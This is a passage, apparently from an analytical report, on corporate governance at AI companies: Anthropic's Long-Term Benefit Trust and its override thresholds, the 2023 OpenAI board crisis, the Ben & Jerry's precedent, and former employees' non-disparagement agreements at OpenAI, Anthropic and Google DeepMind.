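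| Directors the trust could elect | Entitled from | Seats filled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Autumn 2023 | May 2024 |
| Two | July 2024 | May 2025 |
| A majority | November 2024 | April 2026 |

The first director they chose was Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and an official in the first Trump White House, joined in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement did not mention that the trust had chosen Liddell, but loops inferred it from who had filled the other seats. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April, giving the trust's appointees a majority 17 months after the trust became entitled to one.

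By then Anthropic had enlarged the board to seven seats, which let both Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, stay while the trust filled four. On a five-seat board, the trust would have filled three seats and the preferred stockholders one, leaving only one for the common stockholders to fill, so one of the Amodeis would have had to leave.

The trust's majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, the Amodeis and Razavi. Under the charter, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so the Amodeis and Razavi would have won a disagreement between the two groups about when to release a model. In a vote to dismiss Dario Amodei, his conflict would presumably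 have kept him from breaking the tie, but three of six votes would not have been enough to remove him. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the empty seat.

The trust also had trouble filling its own seats. The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the antipoverty charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, a charity. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. The next trustee, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, did not join until June 2025.

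Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January 2026, when Bahl and Robinson left (Anthropic, 2026). That left three trustees when the trust chose Liddell and Narasimhan. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became the fourth in July. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The ban on financial stakes evidently did not stop a trustee from moving straight to a paid job at the company.

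None of the later trustees shares Christiano's background in technical AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Experience running large institutions is useful for choosing directors but less useful for judging whether a company's claims about its own model are true. The trustees would need to make that judgment in the sort of emergency for which Anthropic created the trust.

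### The override clause

Anthropic did not expect to get the trust's new structure right on the first try, so it included override clauses, which it called "failsafe" provisions. These let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that the required majority would rise over time but did not publish the figures.

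Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter from the state of Delaware in June 2024. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) showed that stockholders could reach the threshold either through separate votes by three groups or through a single vote of all the voting shares.

| Votes needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
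| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | 75% |
| Or a single vote of all voting shares | 75% | 85% |

In the separate votes, all three groups had to agree. If the seven founders held equal numbers of voting shares, any four of them could give the founders' consent before November 2025. Afterward it took six, so two founders could block the change. The Series A investors also had a say out of proportion to the $124 million they had invested. If Tallinn and other investors worried about AI risk held more than half of that stock, they could protect the trust even if every later investor wanted to get rid of it. They could not do so in the single vote, where each group's shares were added to the rest.

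Neither method counted Class T stock or nonvoting preferred stock. FTX's stake and the much larger stakes that Amazon and Google acquired carried no votes, so they made no difference. Employees' voting shares counted, but only in the single vote.

Leaving nonvoting stock out of the count made the trust harder to remove. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and abolishing the trust over the founders' objections takes 85% of the shares counted. The founders hold 12 voting shares, a business partner holds 30 nonvoting shares, and other investors and employees hold 58 voting shares. If every share counted, the partner and the others would have 88% and could abolish the trust. Since only the 70 voting shares count, the others have 58 out of 70, or 83%, and fall short.

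If the company then sells 20 new voting shares to investors, the founders have 12 votes out of 90. Everyone else has 87% and can remove the trust without the founders' votes. If it sells 20 nonvoting shares instead, the balance of votes does not change. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars can therefore weaken or preserve its mission guardian by choosing which kind of stock to sell, without changing the guardian's written powers.

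Changing the trust's powers in the charter also required approval from 75% of the board. On a full board of seven, that meant six directors, including at least three of the trust's four. This protection applied to the charter, but the trust also depended on a separate trust agreement that Anthropic had not published.

### Could shareholders make the trust powerless?

Before the thresholds were public, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Amazon and Google might have held enough shares to overrule it. Stockholders might not have needed to vote, because trustees who expected to lose their powers would have had reason to avoid a confrontation. He saw little harm in publishing the trust agreement, or at least the thresholds, and suspected that Anthropic had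 kept them private because they would look bad.

He conceded that somebody should perhaps be able to overrule the trustees, and there is a good case for an override. Five people who choose their own successors could become careless or start using the company for their own ends. Without an override, investors would have had little protection against this beyond a lawsuit, and might have refused to invest. The important details are how hard the override is to use and who can use it.

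The charter was more favorable to the trust on both points than Stein-Perlman had feared. After reading it, he tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable," though he could not work out who held how many votes, partly because only some Series C shares had votes. He had also worried that stockholders' right to enforce the trust might let them control it. Someone independent of Anthropic told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the trust's own rules, but he had not verified this.

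Amazon and Google had no votes, so his fear about them was mistaken. Anthropic confirmed in its October 2026 filing for the stock market listing that the holders of its nonvoting stock were mainly strategic business partners. A large partner can still pressure a company, for example through the terms on which it supplies computing power, but it could not vote to remove the trust.

The secrecy of the trust agreement was a more lasting problem. Morley and colleagues had written that the same procedures governed changes to the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts, and that a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees. But loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that let other stockholders override the trust. Under the charter, Class T stock could be converted into ordinary common stock only with the trust's consent, so loops reasoned that any override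 had to be in the trust agreement. The charter also implied that the trust had signed a private voting agreement, which might have limited its choice of directors. On October 22, four days before Anthropic's filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

The thresholds protected the trust better against outside investors who wanted faster growth than against founders who had changed their minds about safety or had come to believe that faster growth was the safe choice. No group of investors could win the separate votes without most of the founders, and investors could win the single vote only if the founders' share of the votes had fallen to 15% or less. The founders could have joined with friendly investors to overrule trustees who had turned against them.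 Mowshowitz reads the rules for the listed company in a similar way, as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

A reader of Stein-Perlman's original post raised a different doubt, that few governance bodies are very effective in practice, whatever their formal powers. The trust's slowness in choosing directors gives this some support. Between November 2024 and May 2025 it was entitled to choose most of Anthropic's directors, but it had chosen only Kreps, who served alongside the Amodeis and Razavi. If the 75% rule counted directors in office instead of seats, the other three could have given the board's consent to removing the trust's powers under the charter without Kreps's vote.

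## OpenAI's board, investors and staff in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit board could protect the company's mission much better than Anthropic's trust could. It could dismiss the chief executive, it had no duty to investors, and no majority of investors could overrule it. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving.

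### From dismissal to return

The board had six members by then, so four votes were enough to replace Altman. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever had wanted to replace Altman for at least a year, but did not think it feasible until several directors had left and the board was no longer "obviously friendly" to Altman.

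According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence against Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email, only to the outside directors, because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear" if he learned of them.

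According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), the four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman and told him in a video call at noon on Friday, November 17. They made Murati interim chief executive. Their public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned in protest.

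OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, by Sutskever's account, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible as a statement of the directors' duties, since investors had accepted that the mission came first. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that he did not think this was such a case.

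Over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were more open to it, Toner most of all. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call, but the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

Altman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate his return. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. The directors told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman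 and resigns*.

On Monday a letter circulated in which employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. The number of signatures rose from more than 500 (Fortune, 2023) to more than 700 (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*), and by the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023). The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, which left three directors resisting the letter's demands.

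The board gave in on November 22, and Altman returned as chief executive, though not at first as a director. D'Angelo kept his seat, and the other directors stepped down. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board. Microsoft gained a board observer.

### Who could do what

| | Formal power | Pressure it could apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
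| The board | Dismiss and appoint the chief executive; choose its own members | Refuse to yield, at the risk of losing the company |
| Microsoft | A say in "major decisions" affecting its commercial use of the technology; no board seat | Hire Altman and the staff |
| Venture investors | None over the board | Withdraw the offer to buy employees' units |
| Staff | None; their units carried no vote | Leave |

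Microsoft's say in major decisions was the closest thing to a veto that any outsider had, but it did not prevent Sam Altman's dismissal. The directors gave Microsoft only a few minutes' notice, which suggests they did not think its say extended to the choice of chief executive. The venture firms had even less say in the company's decisions.

Nobody could legally remove the directors. They resigned because they came to think holding out would do more harm than giving in. Toner later testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, California Insider reported. If the staff had left for different employers or stopped working on advanced AI, the directors could have argued that losing the company was justified. But the offer meant nearly the same people could continue nearly the same work under Altman at Microsoft,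 which had a license to OpenAI's technology and no body charged with protecting the mission.

Nadella described his motives differently. He testified that he feared the staff would leave en masse, which would have been very bad for both companies, and that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees." According to Courthouse News, he also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's xAI, or starting their own company. These aims are compatible with wanting Altman back at OpenAI. But Microsoft was a defendant in the case and had reason to present itself as a worried partner.

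Microsoft also influenced the choice of the next board. Unredacted messages show that its executives discussed possible directors with Altman, according to GeekWire, although Microsoft had no right to appoint any of them. Microsoft had previously avoided asking for a larger role on the board for fear of annoying regulators, but during the crisis it came to see instability at OpenAI as the greater risk, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

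### The tender offer

When the board fired Altman, OpenAI's employees were a few weeks away from a chance to sell some of their profit participation units (PPUs). Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion, almost three times its $29 billion valuation earlier that year. The offer was due to end in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent any money. Fortune called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman, but Thrive continued to prepare it on the assumption that he would return.

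An employee whose vested units were worth $3 million at the offer price would have had about $1 million at the earlier valuation. If the offer had collapsed and the next buyer had paid the old price, she would have lost $2 million on paper and had to wait for another chance to sell. If most of her colleagues had left and the company had failed, she would have lost all $3 million. She could expect to avoid both losses if Altman came back.

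An employee could not carry out a threat to leave without losing money, because a mass departure would have made her units nearly worthless. Microsoft's offer reduced that loss. Nadella testified that hiring Altman and his team might have cost Microsoft nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar, which also reports that Microsoft finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal. Spread over 770 people, $25 billion comes to about $32 million each. That is far more than several years' salary, so Microsoft presumably expected to replace much of the equity they would give up.

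If Microsoft had made up $2 million of the $3 million the employee stood to lose, leaving would have cost her $1 million, and the directors would have had more reason to believe her threat to move there. If the threat succeeded, she would not have to move. The sale to Thrive closed the following February, at a reported valuation of $80 billion.

### How far money explains the outcome

Someone who thought staff cared only about their equity would have predicted the revolt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* credits Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force" with Altman's return, and takes the episode as a sign that OpenAI may already have moved far from its original commitments. Fortune's reporter understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the employees' letter. If so, the letter was partly the work of investors who had no formal way to pressure the board.

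But one would expect the same thing if the staff were loyal to Altman or angry with the board. Brockman gave up his job on the first day, before Microsoft had offered him another. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern." An employee could believe this and want the company to survive for the sake of its mission, her friends' jobs or her own research.

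The directors' handling of the dismissal made them easy to oppose. Nadella said he could not get a clear explanation for the dismissal and called the affair "amateur city." According to PYMNTS, even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, said the process had "seriously damaged our trust" and promised to investigate it. In their letter, the employees criticized the directors' competence as well as their decision. They cited a recommendation by OpenAI's remaining executives that the board make way for a "qualified board" that could stabilize the company.

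Fortune (2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever's memo also accused him of creating a bad environment for developing safe AGI. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Distrust and safety concerns are hard to separate, since a board that cannot believe its chief executive cannot rely on what he tells it about safety. Still, employees heard no specific safety concern that weekend to weigh against their jobs and money.

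Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had relied on Murati for much of his information without checking it with the people concerned, and did not know of any director who had spoken to them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." A better-prepared board might have won over part of the staff, or at least persuaded some of them to wait.

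The letter is weak evidence of its signers' opinions of Altman, because an employee could distrust him and still prefer his return to the end of the company. Whatever her own reasons, Murati signed it after supplying much of the evidence against him. In recorded testimony played at the 2026 trial, she said that he told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos," according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

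Sutskever's conduct is often the best evidence on the question of money, but it is mixed. He voted to dismiss Altman despite holding a large stake in OpenAI. He testified that on the Saturday he was not concerned about losing his equity, and that he later supported Altman's return because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. He called this reversal "a Hail Mary." However, he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal, so he may not have realized that his vote put his fortune at risk, and he changed sides once he could see the danger.

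Sutskever's lawyer would not let him say how much his OpenAI stake was worth in 2023. It was worth about $5 billion by November 2025 and later about $7 billion, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had a financial interest in OpenAI's success when he testified, though this doesn't mean that he lied about his motives.

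The number of people who had already signed may also have influenced others to sign. When 500 of about 700 colleagues have threatened to leave, someone who would have liked to stay under a new chief executive has to consider who else will stay. As in a bank run, joining can make sense even for someone who thinks the run is a mistake. Anyone who refused also risked standing out if Altman returned, and by Monday night only 23 people had not signed. Outsiders cannot tell from a signature whether the person was enthusiastic, indifferent or afraid of being one of the few who refused.

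Because 97% of employees signed, their motives are impossible to separate. If equity had been decisive, employees with valuable units should have signed more readily than those with few, but too few people declined to measure much difference. People who had joined within the past year would generally have had no vested units to sell to Thrive, and most of them must have signed too. That counts against the idea that everyone wanted cash from the tender offer. Money may still have mattered to these newer employees, because their unvested units would also have lost value if OpenAI had collapsed.

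The evidence is better on what the money made possible. Employees did not have to choose between their finances and their loyalties, as they would have if Altman's dismissal had raised the value of their units. Microsoft could also afford to offer them jobs. Without that offer, their threat to leave would have been less believable, and carrying it out would have done less damage to OpenAI's mission, so the directors might have held out longer.

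### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

Critics usually worry that mission guardians will do too little, because guardians depend on investors for money and on founders and staff for the work. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that guardians may also do too much. They limit this concern to guardians who choose their own successors and can override investors for a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. By their count, only three companies have had such guardians: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

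OpenAI's nonprofit might have to stop the company from making money to fulfill its purpose. Other companies with controlling foundations do not have this conflict. The trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate company, uses its income to support a school, and the foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk funds medical research, so both need their companies to make money.

The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To close the deal, it agreed to an 11-member board on which nine directors would choose their own successors. These directors were responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2008, for example, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after the board objected,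 according to the board.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would let its Israeli licensee's contract expire at the end of 2022, because the licensee also sold ice cream in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Unilever had opposed the decision. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, politicians condemned the company, and the licensee sued.

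Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, but the ice cream dispute explains only part of the fall because the company had also just reported disappointing results. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, though other causes are more likely to have contributed over a longer period. Either figure is far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

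The directors did not get what they wanted either. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, which left him in a stronger position than before. The directors sued Unilever the next month and again in 2024. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new owner set term limits that removed the board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned after refusing to sign its code of conduct, and former directors have challenged the changes in court.

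Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble" because the guardians hurt investors and set back their own mission. They see it at OpenAI, where the directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and the people most concerned about safety left, including Sutskever and Murati, who started competing companies. Fried told Gioino that the result was the opposite of what the directors had intended, but that he was not accusing them of being bad people or of doing the wrong thing.

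The comparison is useful, but two cases cannot show how often guardians backfire. The paper discloses that Fried has worked as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The evidence of harm is weaker for OpenAI than for Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI's investors lost nothing in the end, and the tender offer went ahead. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling very powerful AI soon afterward. But he testified that he left because he had a "big new vision" better suited to a new company. He had wanted Altman gone for a year before the vote, so he might not have stayed even if the board had done nothing.

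Both boards also failed because others had the power to get around them. Ben & Jerry's directors could object to sales in Israel, but Unilever could hand over the business there. OpenAI's directors could fire Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. A reader who wanted stronger guardians could draw the opposite conclusion, that a guardian should not start a fight unless it controls the assets and has the support of the people it needs. Fried and Reiter's point would still hold in a weaker form, because a guardian that misjudges its own power can leave its mission worse off than if it had done nothing.

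### Would an investor override help?

Fried and Reiter propose a "kill switch," an override clause like the one Anthropic adopted for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The clause is meant mainly to deter guardians from acting unreasonably, since they know that a large majority of stockholders can remove them. If they act unreasonably anyway, investors can remove them without destroying the company. Fried told Gioino that such guardians can push a company in a certain direction but "can't go too far."

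Fried and Reiter think stockholders would be unlikely to use the override against guardians who were right. They argue that if humanity were really at risk, most stockholders would not strongly oppose directors trying to protect it, and that public criticism or the threat of government intervention might deter those who did.

This reassurance works best where investors can see the danger for themselves. Suppose a trust's directors want to hold back a model because they believe releasing it carries a 5% chance of disaster. The delay would cost shareholders $50 billion, and investors put the chance at one in 10,000. If investors accepted the 5% figure, many would support the delay, and the company would hardly need a guardian. The company needs a guardian when investors disagree, but an override then gives the decision to the people who would lose money from the delay. Like the engineer with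 $4 million in shares, they have a motive to believe the lower estimate.

A guardian might therefore fail when it is needed. As Stein-Perlman had pointed out, this could happen without a vote, and outsiders might never learn of the disagreement. Gioino notes that the clause may make Anthropic's guardians irrelevant under real pressure. Fried and Reiter themselves accept that it reduces the guardians' ability to pursue their mission and makes them more likely to do too little.

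How serious this is depends on the terms. Anthropic's early thresholds were high enough to give its founders a large say in any removal, so the clause is less like an investor veto than Fried and Reiter's description implies. A low threshold would leave the guardians with little more than an advisory role.

OpenAI's investors had no power to override the board, yet most of its directors were out within five days. A formal override clause at least specifies who must agree and how many votes they need, while a staff revolt has no such rules. But under such a clause employees could still leave and a large partner could still hire them, so the clause would add a second way for directors to be overruled.

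### What other founders chose

*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as prominent early adopters of structures that give safety legal or organizational priority over profit. After the trouble at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, Fried and Reiter expect few other companies to choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They add that guardians at one or two companies would do little good if competitors took up the projects those companies abandoned.

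Sutskever and Murati, the two best-known people to leave OpenAI after the crisis, did not copy its design in their own companies. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Gioino reports that neither company has a mission guardian. At Thinking Machines, Murati's board vote reportedly outweighs those of all the other directors combined. That protects her from being dismissed as Altman was, and it can protect a cautious founder from impatient investors, but nobody inside the company can overrule her if she is the impatient one.

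Musk started xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. It had dropped that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission.

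## Exit agreements and the freedom to criticise, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and telling them that they could lose their vested equity if they refused. An employee who wanted to criticize the company on her own after leaving was in a much weaker position than the staff had been in November 2023, when nearly all of them defied the board together and kept their equity.

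### What departing staff had to sign

Under the 2023 agreement that OpenAI wrote for Aestas, the company that held employees' profit participation units (PPUs), a departing employee lost all her units, including vested ones, unless she signed a general release within 60 days. The agreement described the release only as a surrender of legal claims and did not mention criticism. The promise not to criticize was in the General Release itself, which OpenAI (2024) gave to people who were already leaving.

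| Subject | What the employee agreed to |
| --- | --- |
| Payment | She keeps her vested units and receives nothing more |
| Legal claims | She gives up every claim the law lets her waive, known or unknown, including whistleblowing claims |
| Government agencies | She may give them information but may not collect money from any resulting case |
| Secrecy | She never reveals the terms, except to a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or close family |
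| Company information | She keeps it confidential, including "staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies" |
| Criticism | She makes no disparaging statement calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation |
| Breach | She owes damages and legal fees, and OpenAI can recover the units |
| Disputes | They go to private arbitration, not to a court |

The ban on criticism had no end date and no exception for true statements. It also protected OpenAI's officers, directors and equity holders, so criticising an investor might have broken it. The main exceptions were for legal orders and for rights that employees cannot sign away, such as the right under federal labor law to act together over working conditions.

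The secrecy clause prevented a former employee from explaining her silence. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, according to the original Vox story, which Willison quotes. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether someone who had left quietly was content or had signed the agreement.

OpenAI could still try to take back her units if she signed the agreement and broke it years later. The amount she could lose by speaking out would also grow with the company's valuation, which had almost tripled during 2023.

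The Aestas agreement allowed 60 days, but the release expired after seven. Vox reports that one employee asked for another week to review the papers and was told that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. A company representative warned another employee that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book." Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual."

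A court might have refused to enforce the ban on criticism, because a contract normally requires each side to give something and OpenAI was offering only equity that the employee had already earned. But to find out, the employee would have had to risk that equity in a private arbitration in which the loser paid both sides' legal fees.

### Equity that its owner cannot sell

The Aestas agreement also let OpenAI cancel the vested units of anyone it had removed for cause, or removed because it decided in good faith that their continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. OpenAI could force former employees to sell their units back at fair market value. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that this worried people who had told the tax authorities, on receiving their units, that the fair market value was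 $0. Those filings gave the units' value on the day of the grant, when a claim on future profits can be worth nothing for tax purposes, so they did not determine what OpenAI would have to pay later. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

OpenAI's most practical power was deciding who could take part in tender offers, since employees could not otherwise sell their units without its consent. When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign the first set of papers, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units. Instead, it wrote that unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" while the company was private.

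Suppose he held vested units worth $2 million at the latest tender price. If he could join the next sale, they would be worth close to $2 million to him. If OpenAI excluded him, he would have no lawful buyer, so he could not use the units to pay for a house this year. He would have to wait for a stock market listing, a sale of the company or a distribution of profits, none of which OpenAI had promised. If he thought there was an even chance of a listing in five years at the same price, expected nothing otherwise and wanted a 20% annual return for waiting, the units would be worth about $400,000 to him today, or about $800,000 if he expected the price to double by then.

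Even former employees who had signed got worse terms than current employees. In at least two tender offers, they could sell up to $2 million of units each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Their sales typically came months later. People who had gone to competitors were in a separate group and sold directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. There were three sales between 2021 and early 2024, so a former employee with $6 million of units could have needed all three to sell what a current employee could sell in one.

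### What OpenAI's leaders said and changed

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that its leaders would handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign the release because he wanted to remain free to criticize OpenAI later, though he had no particular revelation in mind. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth, and Time puts it at roughly $2 million. He said he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still applied to him.

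Vox published its first story on May 17. The next day Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop," and that OpenAI had never taken any back. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then obtained the documents. Kwon had signed a termination letter requiring the employee to sign a release to keep vested units, and Altman's signature appeared three times at the end of the Aestas agreement. The signatures do not prove that he knew its terms, because chief executives sign many long documents without reading them closely. In a court declaration in April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked at Anthropic, said Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement,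 Fortune (2025) reports.

Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity also did not address tender offers. The company could let a critic keep vested equity and still prevent them from ever selling it.

On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also removed the ban on disparagement from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the ban was mutual. Former employees whose agreements also barred OpenAI from disparaging them therefore remained bound. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered a majority of past employees.

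OpenAI took another month to change its tender rules. In June, a spokesperson said that "all eligible" current and former employees had been offered the same price in the past, but OpenAI decided who was eligible. Later that month the company gave current and former staff the same sales limit, admitted people who worked at competitors and promised not to force repurchases, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Current staff would still come first if holders wanted to sell more than investors would buy. OpenAI did not specify in the new policy whether former employees could join "donation rounds," in which staff gave vested equity to charity. That winter, it let some former staff sell alongside current employees to the Japanese investor SoftBank, as Fortune (2024) reports.

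### The case for confidentiality and control

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A researcher can carry valuable methods to a competitor in her head, and patents and copyright protect relatively little of what AI companies make. Attorneys quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* give this as a reason companies sue former employees over trade secrets. Disclosing how to get around a model's safeguards can also harm the public.

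Private companies also have reasons to choose their shareholders. An American company with more than 2,000 holders of record may have to publish its finances even if it has not listed its shares. Employees who received equity as pay generally do not count toward that number, but outside buyers do. The Aestas agreement barred transfers that would take the company over the limit. Unapproved sales also attract middlemen who may have no shares to sell. OpenAI (2025) warned investors that transfers without its written consent were void, including sales through funds that claimed to hold its shares.

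OpenAI had a more specific reason for keeping competitors' employees out of its tender offers. By law it had to share certain information with everyone in the same offer, and earlier offers had included detailed financial data and unannounced terms of its deals with Microsoft. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from the only private company to do so.

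These arguments support limits on what people reveal and who can buy shares, but not a ban on criticism that contains no secrets or a rule that someone must promise silence before selling her own units. Companies often offer severance pay in exchange for such promises, and an employee can turn it down without losing anything she has earned. OpenAI kept its confidentiality terms when it dropped its ban on criticism, so it evidently thought it could protect its secrets without the ban.

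### Non-disparagement at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Soon afterward, users of the forum LessWrong alleged that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, including some that signers could not disclose. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied there in July 2024 that the company had included such terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity.

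McCandlish acknowledged that routine use of these terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company had begun removing them in June. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. This promise did not fully release them, so someone who wanted to criticize Anthropic's treatment of staff, for example, might still have hesitated. But if McCandlish's account is right, an employee who refused to sign lost her severance pay and kept the equity she had accumulated over years.

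Google DeepMind's staff were still disputing similar terms in November 2026. *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, an A.V. Club article based on a *Washington Post* report, says their contracts barred them from criticizing Google even after they left. Google said it did not plan to enforce the ban against former employees and had begun leaving it out of new contracts, but it had not amended the old ones. An anonymous employee replied that if the ban was unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people." Google's shares trade publicly, so former employees can sell vested stock without the company's permission, and the main risk they face for criticizing it is a lawsuit.

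### The "right to warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that confidentiality agreements kept the people who knew most from speaking. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect reports of illegal conduct, and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

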